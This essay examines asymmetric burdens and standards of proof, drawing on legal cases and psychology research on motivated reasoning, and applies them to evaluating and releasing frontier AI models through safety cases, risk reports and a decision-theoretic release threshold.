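# Asymmetric burdens of proof in arguments about AI risk and safety cases

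## What a burden of proof is and when an unequal one is a fault

A burden of proof is the duty to supply enough evidence for a claim or lose the decision. The burden is asymmetric when one side of a question has to supply more or better evidence than the other. Criminal courts impose an asymmetric burden on purpose by requiring the prosecution to prove guilt without requiring the defendant to prove innocence. People also impose one unintentionally when they accept weaker evidence for a conclusion they want than for one they don't. Companies, governments and critics disagree about how dangerous the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are and who has to supply the evidence. Both kinds of asymmetry occur in their arguments, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell a deliberate safeguard from a biased reading of the evidence.

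Suppose a company has built a new AI model, and 200 customers are using it in a supervised trial. The product team wants to sell it to everyone. The company runs two tests of whether the model can break into computer systems. It solves none of 40 hacking puzzles, which is reassuring, but it gets into a simulated office network on 9 of 40 attempts. The team sends the alarming result back for rechecking. Engineers find that on three of the nine successful runs someone had left a password in a readable file, so they exclude those runs. After a few more rounds of rechecking, only one success remains, and the team attributes it to luck. The company then releases the model without anyone asking whether a fault in the puzzle test, such as a crashed tool, might explain the zero.

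Suppose the company's rules put the burden of proof on the product team, which must show a release board that the model cannot break into systems. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. For example, the board might have to think the claim is more likely true than not. The default is what happens if nobody proves anything, which in this case is that the trial continues.

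The company can change any one of these without changing the others. It can raise the standard to "almost certain" while the product team still has to make the case and the trial continues in the meantime. It can move the burden to the safety team, which must then show, to the original standard, that the model *can* break into systems before the board will change anything. Or it can change the default, so that the trial ends after a month unless the product team has made its case. When the only possible outcomes are release and no release, moving the burden also changes the default, because whoever bears the burden loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

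The rechecking changed none of the three. The board applied the rules as written, to evidence that had already passed through an uneven filter.

### Producing evidence and persuading with it

Lawyers further divide the burden of proof into two parts, which the legal scholar Solum (1994) describes in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*. The burden of production is the duty to raise an issue and present evidence on it. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence fails to convince. In Solum's example, an injured person sues someone for negligence. If the jury is certain about what caused the injury, the burden of persuasion makes no difference. If the jury can learn nothing about the cause from the evidence, the defendant wins, because the plaintiff had the burden of persuasion. Between those extremes, the outcome depends on the standard of proof. Under the ordinary civil standard,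 a "preponderance of the evidence", the defendant still wins a 50/50 case.

An American dispute over special education shows that the burden of proof can decide a case. O'Connor (2005) recounts the dispute in the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Schaffer v. Weast*. An administrative judge heard three days of evidence on whether a Maryland school district had offered a disabled boy a suitable program. The judge thought the evidence was close, held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. An appeals court put the burden back on the parents because they were asking for a change, and the Supreme Court agreed. O'Connor added that very few cases are so evenly balanced, so we should not expect the burden of persuasion alone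 to decide most disputes. The statute also set a default for the interim, which kept the child in his current placement until the dispute was resolved.

She thought the parents' most plausible argument was that the school knew more than they did. She answered that Congress had already dealt with this by requiring the school to open its records and by letting parents who disagreed with its evaluation get an independent one at public expense. The school had to hand over evidence, but the parents still had to persuade with it. The philosophers Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, point to income tax as a case where both duties fall on the party with the information. Taxpayers must prove their income because they know the facts and keep the records. An AI developer is in a similar position, since it holds the model, the logs and the results of tests that nobody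 else has seen.

A change of standard can matter as much as a change of burden. *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a 12-year-old boy who a New York judge found had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge conceded that the evidence might not prove the theft "beyond a reasonable doubt", the criminal standard, but state law required only a preponderance of the evidence for juveniles. He sent the boy to a training school for 18 months, which could be extended to six years in total. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that the criminal standard applied to children too.

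### Presumption in ordinary argument

Outside the courts, discussions of the burden of proof usually start with Richard Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). According to *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007), he added his treatment of presumption in the third edition, of 1830. Whately calls a presumption in favor of a claim a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that the claim stands until someone brings a sufficient reason against it. He said this does not make the claim probable. His examples include the innocence of an accused person and the continuation of existing institutions, but he largely relied on common sense to decide where a presumption lies. Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that no authority enforces such rules in everyday argument. Walton's *Burden of Proof* (1988) relies less on intuition. It defines the burden as an allocation,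 within a reasoned dialogue, of how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other reasonably. Four things set the burden at the outset: what each side is trying to prove, the rules of the discussion, how plausible each claim is to begin with, and special considerations such as safety.

### Why standards come out unequal

People can defend unequal standards of proof when one claim was more probable than its rival beforehand, or when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. These reasons correspond to plausibility and safety on Walton's list. Desire can also lead people to apply unequal standards, but the list doesn't include it.

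Criminal law gives the clearest example of setting a standard of proof by how bad each mistake would be. Justice Harlan, concurring with Brennan, reasoned that a lower standard would free fewer guilty people but convict more innocent ones, and that society regards a wrongful conviction as far worse than a wrongful acquittal. In a private suit over money, neither mistake is worse in general, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court stated the general principle that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the parties. Dare and Kingsbury apply this reasoning to safety with the example of a householder who offers his ladder to a man cleaning the gutters. The householder has to show that the ladder is sound, because a fall is so much worse than a dirty gutter.

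An assessment of an AI model can err through false clearance (judging a dangerous model safe) or false alarm (judging a safe model dangerous). If false clearance does more harm, it makes sense to require stronger evidence of safety than of danger, and decision theory gives an exact threshold based on the ratio of the two harms. Caution is not always less harmful, though, because a false alarm about a model that finds security flaws may leave those flaws open for longer.

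This calculation needs probabilities, which may be unavailable. Solum distinguishes risk, where one can estimate the chances, from ignorance, where one cannot. Under ignorance, people can treat every outcome as equally likely, guard against the worst or gamble on the best, and he finds no conclusive argument for any of these as a general rule. Treating outcomes as equally likely also gives different probabilities depending on how the outcomes are divided. Two outcomes get a half each, but if one is split in two, each of the three gets a third. A burden of proof still produces a decision in such cases, but the choice of who should bear it then depends more on values than on arithmetic.

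Prior probability works differently. Suppose that models of a certain size have almost never been able to break into networks, so the chance that a new one can is 1 in 100 before any test. Suppose also that an alarming result is ten times as probable from a model with the ability as from one without it. After one such result, the chance rises to about 9 percent. Had it started at 1 in 2, the same result would have raised it to about 91 percent. Both calculations give the evidence the same weight, and a skeptic who asks for more evidence in the first case does so because the starting probability is lower. Dare and Kingsbury make a similar point about scientific consensus. Defenders of an established theory seem to face a lighter burden because earlier researchers have already met much of it.

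A company might defend its rechecking on these grounds if the network result was the surprising one. To be consistent, it would also have to recheck surprising good news.

The product team's wish to sell the model would be equally strong whether the model was dangerous or harmless, so it doesn't support either conclusion. A defender could reply that the wish reflects real harms to the company from not selling, such as lost revenue and a competitor pulling ahead. Those harms belong in the standard the board sets, where people can see them and argue about their size. If the company also reads the tests more leniently because of them, it counts them twice, and the second time is hidden.

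Psychologists call reasoning motivated when the wish to reach a particular conclusion shapes it, usually without the reasoner noticing. Thomas Gilovich describes people as asking whether they *can* believe what they like and whether they *must* believe what they dislike. The preferred conclusion can also be that something is dangerous. For example, a campaigner whose reputation depends on a warning has a motive to leave an alarming result unexamined.

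Motive can still be a sensible guide to who should do the checking. Dare and Kingsbury explain the old rule of "buyer beware" by noting that the seller of a used car knows more about it, but the buyer has the stronger reason to find its faults. In the invented case, the people with a motive to find faults in the alarming test did all the checking, and no one with the opposite motive went through the puzzles.

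### Weighing evidence and deciding when to act

How bad a mistake would be affects how strongly the evidence must favor an answer before anyone acts on it, but not how strongly the evidence does favor it. The weight of a piece of evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. In the network example the ratio was ten, and it would stay at ten whether a wrong decision would lose someone a dollar or kill them.

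Walton describes a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He reasonably handles it as if it were loaded, though he need not believe that it is. Dare and Kingsbury read the presumption of innocence in the same way, as a rule for how courts treat the accused, not a belief about what the accused did. Likewise, a company can hold back a model it thinks is probably safe without contradicting itself.

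The history of stomach ulcers shows what goes wrong when people treat the questions as one. In the early 1980s doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence for a bacterium in 1983 and ran a double-blind trial of antibiotics in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotic treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury present this as a burden of proof that was too high, but concede that the doctors had some justification. Acid-suppressing drugs healed about 95 percent of cases with few side effects, while the early antibiotics had unpleasant ones. That is a decent reason to demand strong evidence before changing a prescription, but not to keep evidence out of a discussion, as a gastroenterology society did when it turned down Marshall's study for its annual meeting, one of only eight refusals among 67 submissions.

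It is harder to say when unequal rechecking is a fault, because choosing where to look is itself an action with consequences. If false clearance is the worse mistake, the company had more reason to recheck the puzzles than the network. Selective scrutiny, which means checking unwelcome evidence harder, longer or more often than welcome evidence, also distorts a record even when every correction is right. Suppose there are 100 reassuring results and 100 alarming ones, with ten wrong in each group, and a recheck catches half of all errors. A team that rechecks only the alarming group ends up with five false alarms and ten false clearances. A board can allow for this imbalance only if it knows that the reassuring results weren't rechecked.

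### Frontier AI, safety cases and risk reports

The AI systems at issue are mostly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build. The term also has legal versions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, takes its scope from definitions in California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act.

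A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries, including car making and healthcare, have since adopted it. For frontier AI, the developer would normally write the case for the people deciding on release and any regulator or outside reviewer with access. The format places the burden of proof on the developer, at least formally. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have drafted model versions. Feakins and colleagues complain that the AI versions concentrate on the moment of release, whereas engineers in other fields build the argument from the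 start of a system's development.

A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its own models. Anthropic issued the first under its current policy in February 2026 and expects to publish one every three to six months, separately from the "system card" that accompanies each new model. The August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages. It disclosed an unreleased model more capable than the company's Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic writes these reports and chooses the outside reviewers, but it says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

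Anyone can read the published version, and some people outside the company read it closely. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been skeptical of the exercise but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. His verdict was moderately favorable, on the condition that the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

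## How people test welcome and unwelcome conclusions differently

Gilovich's two questions, "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?", amount to two standards of proof. Some supporting evidence is enough to meet the first, and almost any claim has some. Under the second, a person can refuse to accept a claim as long as the evidence for it has a flaw, and most evidence has one. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, report that people even choose between these standards openly. When researchers asked what standard should settle a factual question, people picked a paraphrase of "Can I?" if they wanted to accept the claim and a paraphrase of "Must I?" if they wanted to reject it.

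Neither standard is unreasonable in itself. Dawson and colleagues cite O. J. Simpson, whom a criminal jury acquitted and a civil jury held liable for the same killings, and attribute the different verdicts to the courts' different standards of proof. But a court sets its standard before it hears the evidence, while someone reasoning alone can set it after seeing which way the evidence points.

### How a wish affects reasoning

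In the 1970s, critics argued that psychologists had never shown that wishes affect beliefs. People might draw flattering conclusions simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, thought the dispute had lasted partly because researchers had not explained how a wish could affect reasoning. On her account, people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational, and they draw it only if they find a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. But the wish influences which facts they recall and which rules of inference they apply. They don't notice this, so they feel objective.

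Some of her evidence concerns memory. Researchers led some people to think introversion was desirable and others to think extraversion was, then asked them to recall times they had behaved in either way. The people led to see introversion as desirable recalled more introverted behavior. In a second experiment, they also recalled it faster.

Other evidence concerns rules of inference. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Readers learn how reliable the witness is and how common green cabs are, but they usually ignore how common the cabs are. When Ginossar and Trope (1987) asked some people to answer as if they were the green cab company's lawyer, those people did use this fact, and they gave much lower estimates of the chance that the cab was green when green cabs were rare. Kunda took this as a sign that people look for a rule that suits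 them, but she conceded that the pretend lawyers might just have thought harder about the problem.

People's wishes influence what they believe, but only as far as they can find a justification. People who had agreed to endorse a law restricting free speech became less opposed to it than others were, but they stayed opposed. Gilovich found something similar among sports fans in 1983. When he reminded fans of a losing team about a fluke that might have decided the game, they recovered their faith in the team and expected it to do better in a rematch. They lost faith when there was no fluke to blame. The product team that attributed its model's last successful break-in to luck was in the same position as the fans who were reminded of a fluke.

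### Capital punishment, saliva strips and the four cards

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on unequal standards in 1979. As Kunda describes it, they recruited people who favored or opposed capital punishment and showed them two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies used different methods and reached opposite conclusions. Participants were harder on the methods of whichever study contradicted their view, objecting to its small sample, nonrandom selection or lack of controls. These are proper scientific objections, but whether people raised them depended on what the study had concluded. After reading both studies, the two groups were further apart than before. According to Edwards and Smith (1996), Lord's team proposed that people take arguments that fit their beliefs at face value and scrutinize those that don't.

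Two details in Kunda's account make the participants look more reasonable. The experimenters supplied the criticisms and counterarguments, so the experiment doesn't show that people think up lopsided objections on their own. And after reading only one study, before seeing any criticism of it, participants on both sides moved toward its conclusion.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) measured scrutiny by how long people kept looking at evidence. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert describes their work in a newspaper column excerpted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Participants put saliva on a strip that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The experimenters told some of them that green meant they had the deficiency and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color.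 People who were hoping for green stared at it for much longer before they accepted the result. In another of the pair's experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with unflattering facts about him, one at a time, and could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going in search of something good.

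The Wason selection task, a puzzle from 1966, tests whether people look for evidence that could prove a claim wrong. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The player has to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back, turning over only the cards that matter. The E matters because an odd number on its back would break the rule, and the 7 matters because a vowel on its back would. The K and the 4 do not matter because nothing on their backs could break the rule. Usually only about 20 percent of people get this right. The common mistakes are to turn over the 4 and to leave out the 7.

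Dawson and colleagues gave 44 Cornell undergraduates a version with something personal at stake. The students learned from a questionnaire whether they were high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. The experimenter then described a study of monks and rabbis. Some students had to test the hypothesis that everyone in the study with low lability had died early, and others tested the same hypothesis about high lability. Each student chose two of four cards, which read "low emotional lability", "high emotional lability", "early death" and "late death". For the hypothesis about low lability, the right choices were "low emotional lability" and "late death". Of the 24 students whose hypothesis linked their own type to early death, 11 (46 percent) chose correctly, compared with two of the other 20 (10 percent).

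A second experiment, with 80 students, used stereotypes and let people pick any number of cards. Of the students who tested an insulting stereotype about their own group, such as women testing "All women are bad drivers", 52 percent chose the correct cards. Of the rest, who tested a flattering stereotype or an insulting one about another group, 16 percent did. People also know the flattering stereotypes about their own group, but they tested those no better than other students did, so familiarity doesn't explain the result.

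In both experiments, the students who had a reason to reject the claim did better because more of them picked the card that could refute it, but about half of them still chose wrongly. The pattern may be less consistent outside the laboratory. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* (2015) describes a variant of the task that researchers gave people just before or after the 2012 US presidential election, with claims such as "The incumbent always wins in a year when unemployment drops". How people reasoned depended on a combination of factors, including their ideology and the winner the claim predicted.

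### Whether unequal checking is rational

A result that contradicts a lot of earlier evidence deserves extra checking, because a faulty test becomes a likelier explanation for it. Suppose 1,000 people take a saliva test for a deficiency that 1 percent of them have. Of their strips, 900 work perfectly and 100 are duds that give good or bad news at random. The working strips give about nine people bad news and the duds give about 50, so about 50 of the 59 people with bad news (85 percent) have a dud, compared with about 50 of the 941 people with good news (5 percent). It therefore makes sense for the people with bad news to test again and for most of the others not to, whatever result they wanted. If half of the 1,000 people had the deficiency, 10 percent of each group would have a dud, and they would no longer have this reason to recheck only the bad news.

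The classic experiments have a serious problem because they don't clearly separate people's wishes from their prior beliefs. Ditto and Lopez's participants presumably hoped they were healthy, but most also had good reason to think so. Kunda raised this objection to related experiments in which people who were told they had a fictitious enzyme deficiency rated it as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than other people did. College students tend to assume they are healthier than average, so they might doubt such a test for that reason alone. She raised the same objection to the capital punishment experiment, because a study that contradicts someone's beliefs may simply seem less plausible to them.

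The legal scholar Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties affect beliefs about risk, distinguishes more strictly between two errors in weighing evidence. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* describes his view in terms of likelihood ratios, which represent how much weight new evidence gets. In the first error, a person gives evidence less weight because it conflicts with her existing estimate, so she stays stuck on that estimate even if it is wrong. She can do this without wishing for any particular conclusion. In the second, motivated reasoning, a wish or other goal besides accuracy determines the weight.

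Kahan's rule allows people to recheck surprising results. In the saliva example, a person with the deficiency is 19 times as likely to get a bad reading as a person without it, whether the deficiency is rare or common. Someone who starts with a 1 percent chance of having it reaches about 16 percent after one bad reading, so doubt is still reasonable. After a second bad reading on a fresh strip, the chance is about 78 percent, and a rational skeptic would have changed her mind. Someone who dismisses the second reading because the deficiency is rare is counting its rarity twice.

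### Separating desire from prior belief

An experiment can distinguish the two explanations if it varies what people want without varying what they have reason to believe, for example by giving them a stake at random. In a 1951 experiment, children who knew how many picture cards were in a mixed pack guessed whether they would draw one. More of them expected a picture when it would win them a point than when it would lose them one. In a 1976 experiment, people watched a recorded discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They liked that person better than the other two and rated his or her personality more favorably. Kunda judged that prior beliefs could not explain the dating result, since expecting a date gave the viewers no information about the person. She was less sure about the children, who may have understood the odds but been more willing to bet on the outcome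 they wanted.

To show how people evaluate scientific evidence, which these experiments did not test, Kunda relied partly on her own 1987 study. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, who presumably started with similar beliefs about caffeine, showed no such difference, and the women differed only when the article described the danger as serious. In a later experiment by Kunda and a colleague, people for whom a caffeine study was bad news rated its methods as less sound than others did, but they could still tell its stronger features from its weaker ones.

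The card experiments also partly separate the effect of wanting a rule to be false from the effect of already doubting it. Few students are likely to have had firm views on whether emotional people die young, though most probably expected to live a long time themselves. The stereotype experiment separates the two less well. Earlier research had found that people do better on the Wason task when they already suspect the rule is false, and an Irish American who doesn't drink has both a counterexample to "All Irish are alcoholics" and a reason to resent it.

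A newer approach looks at how people treat weak evidence for conclusions they like. In his doctoral thesis, *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) argues that the rational explanation covers only half of the pattern. It can explain why people doubt good evidence for the other side. But in four studies he found that people also counted anecdotes and the opinion of a single non-expert as evidence when these supported what they preferred to believe. A defender of the rational explanation could answer that a story is easier to believe when it fits what one already knows. That fit would make the story more likely to be true, but one true story is still weak evidence of what usually happens.

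It is still hard to tell wishful thinking from sound reasoning that only looks odd, as Jettinghoff admits, citing Tappin and colleagues (2020) and a meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues (2019). This is hardest in political research, where the two sides differ both in their loyalties and in what they have read and heard. *Skepticism Motivated*, by Carter and McKenna, recounts a 2011 survey in which 78 percent of Americans on the left but only 19 percent on the right thought most scientists agreed that global temperatures were rising. The right was closer to the expert reports on nuclear waste, with 37 percent thinking most scientists agreed that there were safe ways to bury it, compared with 20 percent of the left. Either group's answers could reflect what it wanted to be true or the sources it trusted. Scholars also disagree about whether one side is more biased than the other, as Jonathan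 Baron and John Jost did with Ditto's group in 2019.

In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) write that telling whether a bias came from motivation or from something else is still an open problem for the field. Kunda (1990) read the evidence as showing that the few researchers who had tried to rule out prior beliefs got much the same results as everyone else. Together with Jettinghoff's findings, this makes it likely that desire has an effect of its own. The classic experiments can't show how large the effect is, because in most of them desire and prior belief favored the same conclusion.

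Rigoli's *Bayes or Pascal?* (2026) offers a mathematical model of what that effect might be. The title refers to Pascal's argument that believing in God is the better bet, whatever the evidence, because of what one stands to gain. In Rigoli's model, the mind first works out, unconsciously and correctly, how probable each hypothesis is. It then works out the expected value of accepting each one, and the hypothesis with the higher value becomes the conscious belief. In his example, the evidence gives climate change a probability of only 20 percent. Accepting it is worth 10 to the person if it is real and 2 if it isn't, so the expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting the opposite view has an expected value of only 2, the person comes to believe in climate change despite its low probability. An oil executive, for whom each belief has a different value, might reach the opposite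 conclusion from the same evidence.

Criminal courts, as Harlan explained, also consider how bad each mistake would be, but they do so when choosing how much proof to require. The people in Rigoli's model weigh mistakes similarly without knowing it and take the result for a finding about the world. If the model is right, someone who thinks missing a dangerous AI system would be the worst possible error could overestimate the danger, and someone who mostly fears losing a useful product could underestimate it. Rigoli finds the evidence for motivated reasoning compelling but says the debate is far from settled. His model is theoretical, and he reports no new experiment to test it.

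### When people approve of biased belief

People sometimes think that a biased belief is the right one to hold, whereas Kunda assumed that people want to be objective and fail to notice when they aren't. Cusimano and Lombrozo's *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* (2021) reviews experiments in which participants said what other people ought to believe. In one, a doctor tells someone that their spouse has little chance of recovering from an illness, and optimism would make the spouse's remaining months happier. Participants said the person ought to be more hopeful than the evidence allowed. In another, participants agreed that a newlywed's evidence pointed to a high chance of divorce, but considered him more justified in believing the chance was zero than in believing it was 70 percent. They were also more willing to say that he had enough evidence to believe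 it was zero.

The timing of a belief can matter too. Participants thought that someone deciding whether to open a small business should be realistic about its chances, but that overconfidence was better once the business was open, because it would help the person follow through.

Cusimano and Lombrozo accept that values can legitimately help determine which questions are worth studying, which experiments would do too much harm, and how much evidence a vaccine needs before anyone distributes it. But on the view they call the scientific ethos, values should not affect whether a scientist believes the vaccine is safe. Some philosophers disagree and defend a role for moral considerations in belief.

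Similar attitudes could arise around AI. A safety advocate might feel that criticizing a warning is disloyal to the people it could protect. An employee might feel that colleagues who have worked hard on a model deserve the benefit of the doubt, and once the company has announced a launch date, confidence may seem virtuous, as it did in the small business. This is a guess, because the experiments mostly concerned spouses, friends and personal ventures. People value loyalty more in those settings than they should in a safety review.

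Jettinghoff asked people whether social and emotional considerations should influence factual beliefs. Only those who said yes went on to show a self-serving bias. But in his last two experiments, even people who said they valued evidence above everything else treated anecdotes as evidence when they had a moral reason to. Someone who is careful not to flatter herself may therefore be less careful about a claim that seems to serve a good cause, and people on both sides of the AI debate think they are serving one.

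Carter and McKenna argue that bias is a problem even when it leads to the truth, because a true belief can still be unjustified. Their example is a student who believes in climate change only because everyone around him approves of the belief. He has been exposed to good evidence, but he would have denied climate change just as readily if he had grown up among people who denied it.

### How far the results apply to experts

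Many participants in these experiments were students who made quick judgments about unfamiliar subjects. The people who assess AI models usually know the subject well, work with others and have careers that depend on it.

Knowledge alone does not seem to stop people from judging arguments by whether they agree with them. Carter and McKenna cite a 2006 study by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which the participants who knew the most about politics were also the most likely to do this. Taber and Lodge attributed this to well-informed people being better at finding flaws in arguments they dislike. Careful thought isn't a reliable safeguard either. Kahan, in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, says that goals can unconsciously steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that researchers have observed this in expert scientists.

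Carter and McKenna note a 2016 study by Kahan and colleagues in which political convictions did not affect how experts judged evidence in their specialty. They also cite research suggesting that paying people can reduce this kind of bias. But both findings concern politics, and an engineer who evaluates her own company's model has a different kind of stake. If her bonus depends on the launch, money may add to her bias instead of reducing it. Hutmacher and colleagues think it plausible that people engage in motivated reasoning mainly when a conclusion affects their sense of who they are. That could apply equally to someone who has spent a year building a model and to someone known for warning about it. *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* quotes a similar remark about scientists that the biologist William Beck made in 1957: "When the ego is involved, self-criticism may come hard".

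Dawson and colleagues found that even people who badly want to reject a claim will usually accept it if the evidence is strong enough. Kunda's point about justification suggests that experts are most at risk of bias in fields without settled methods, where they have more room to argue about what counts as strong evidence. Tests of AI models are relatively new, and when a model fails a task, it can be unclear whether it lacked the ability or the test was badly built. A reviewer can therefore often find a defensible reason for either answer.

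Wanting to be accurate might not help such a reviewer. People who want to get the right answer usually think harder and make fewer mistakes, but Kunda suspected that this changes when they also want a particular answer, because they can put the extra effort into justifying it. No one had seriously tested this when she wrote in 1990.

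## How the cost of mistakes decides who must prove what

Even a reviewer with no stake in the answer has to decide how much risk to accept. If a model has a 3 percent chance of being dangerous, she can't decide whether to release it without comparing the harm of releasing a dangerous model with the harm of withholding a safe one. From that comparison she can calculate the highest chance of danger at which release is still justified.

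### The release threshold

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given all the evidence so far. Let D be the loss from a false clearance and S the loss from a false alarm, measured in the same units. Releasing a safe model and withholding a dangerous one are correct decisions, so they count as zero loss.

If the company releases the model, it has a probability p of causing the loss D, so the expected loss is pD. If it withholds the model, there is a probability of 1 − p that the model was safe, so the expected loss is (1 − p)S. Release is the better choice only if

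pD < (1 − p)S

Adding pS to both sides gives p(S + D) < S, and therefore

p < S/(S + D)

If a false clearance would be 24 times as bad as a false alarm, then D = 24S and the threshold is 1/25, or 4 percent. If a false clearance would be 999 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1 percent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which matches the ordinary civil standard. In the earlier example, one alarming test raised the chance that a model could break into networks from 1 percent to about 9 percent. With a 4 percent threshold, the company should then withhold the model, even though it is about 91 percent likely to be safe.

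Only the ratio of D to S matters, so high stakes alone don't justify a demanding standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow makes this point about criminal trials in *Burden of Proof* (2012). A more serious charge makes both a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal worse, so courts need more than the high stakes they often cite to justify their high standard.

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. A 4 percent release threshold is stricter, since it requires more than 96 percent confidence that the model is safe. It also protects everyone the model might harm, whereas Blackstone's ratio protects the accused.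 Someone who wants to treat a model as innocent until proven guilty is assuming that withholding a safe model is worse than releasing a dangerous one.

Kaplow distrusts fixed ratios. He imagines doctors deciding that leaving ten sick patients untreated is better than operating on one healthy person, and calls such formulas absurd. A sensible doctor asks how much the operation would help the sick and how much it would harm the healthy. By the same reasoning, the numbers 24 and 999 are meaningless until someone has estimated the effects a particular release could have.

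### Waiting for another test

A company can also keep a model in restricted use while it runs another test. Suppose again that D = 24S, and the model has a 4 percent chance of being dangerous. Release and withholding then have the same expected loss, 0.96S. A perfect test would remove that loss, so it would be worth running if the delay caused a loss of less than 0.96S.

Real tests sometimes give wrong results. Suppose this one flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, and the company will release the model only if it passes. The chance of releasing a dangerous model is 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004, which adds 0.096S to the expected loss. The chance of withholding a safe one is 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.096, which adds another 0.096S. The total is 0.192S, so waiting for the result is better than either immediate choice if the delay and the test together add less than 0.768S to the expected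 loss.

A test is useless if no result would change the decision. If the model had started with a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous, an alarm would raise that chance to only about 0.9 percent, and the company would release the model anyway. If the chance had started at 50 percent, a pass would lower it to 10 percent, and the company would still withhold the model. This test can affect the decision only if the starting chance is between about 0.5 and 27 percent.

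These quantities are hard to measure. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) counts the work of building a test as well as the computing power, time and staff needed to run it, and warns that no single measure captures how informative a test is.

Withholding a dangerous model prevents only part of the harm it could do. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, warns that a company's own staff could misuse an unreleased model and that thieves could steal it. D should therefore include only the harm that withholding prevents. If poor security reduced D from 24S to 9S, the threshold would rise from 4 to 10 percent. Guarding the model badly would weaken the company's case for withholding it, which is a good reason to improve security, and to test for dangerous abilities earlier, as METR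 recommends.

### Whether scientists should weigh the cost of mistakes

Using the threshold requires someone to estimate p and someone to choose D and S. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can only estimate p and leave D and S to others. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they can't. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered that question.

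Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the claim that the vaccine is safe will fail one of them. Applying the stricter standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet would then have to throw away vaccine that was good enough. An AI model has even more varied uses, and wrongly clearing it as safe would do more harm in some than in others.

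Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that textbooks state the laws of physics without attaching probabilities to them.

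Douglas (2000) raises a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Inductive risk is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists take such risks long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods and classify data. The people who later receive a probability can't see those choices.

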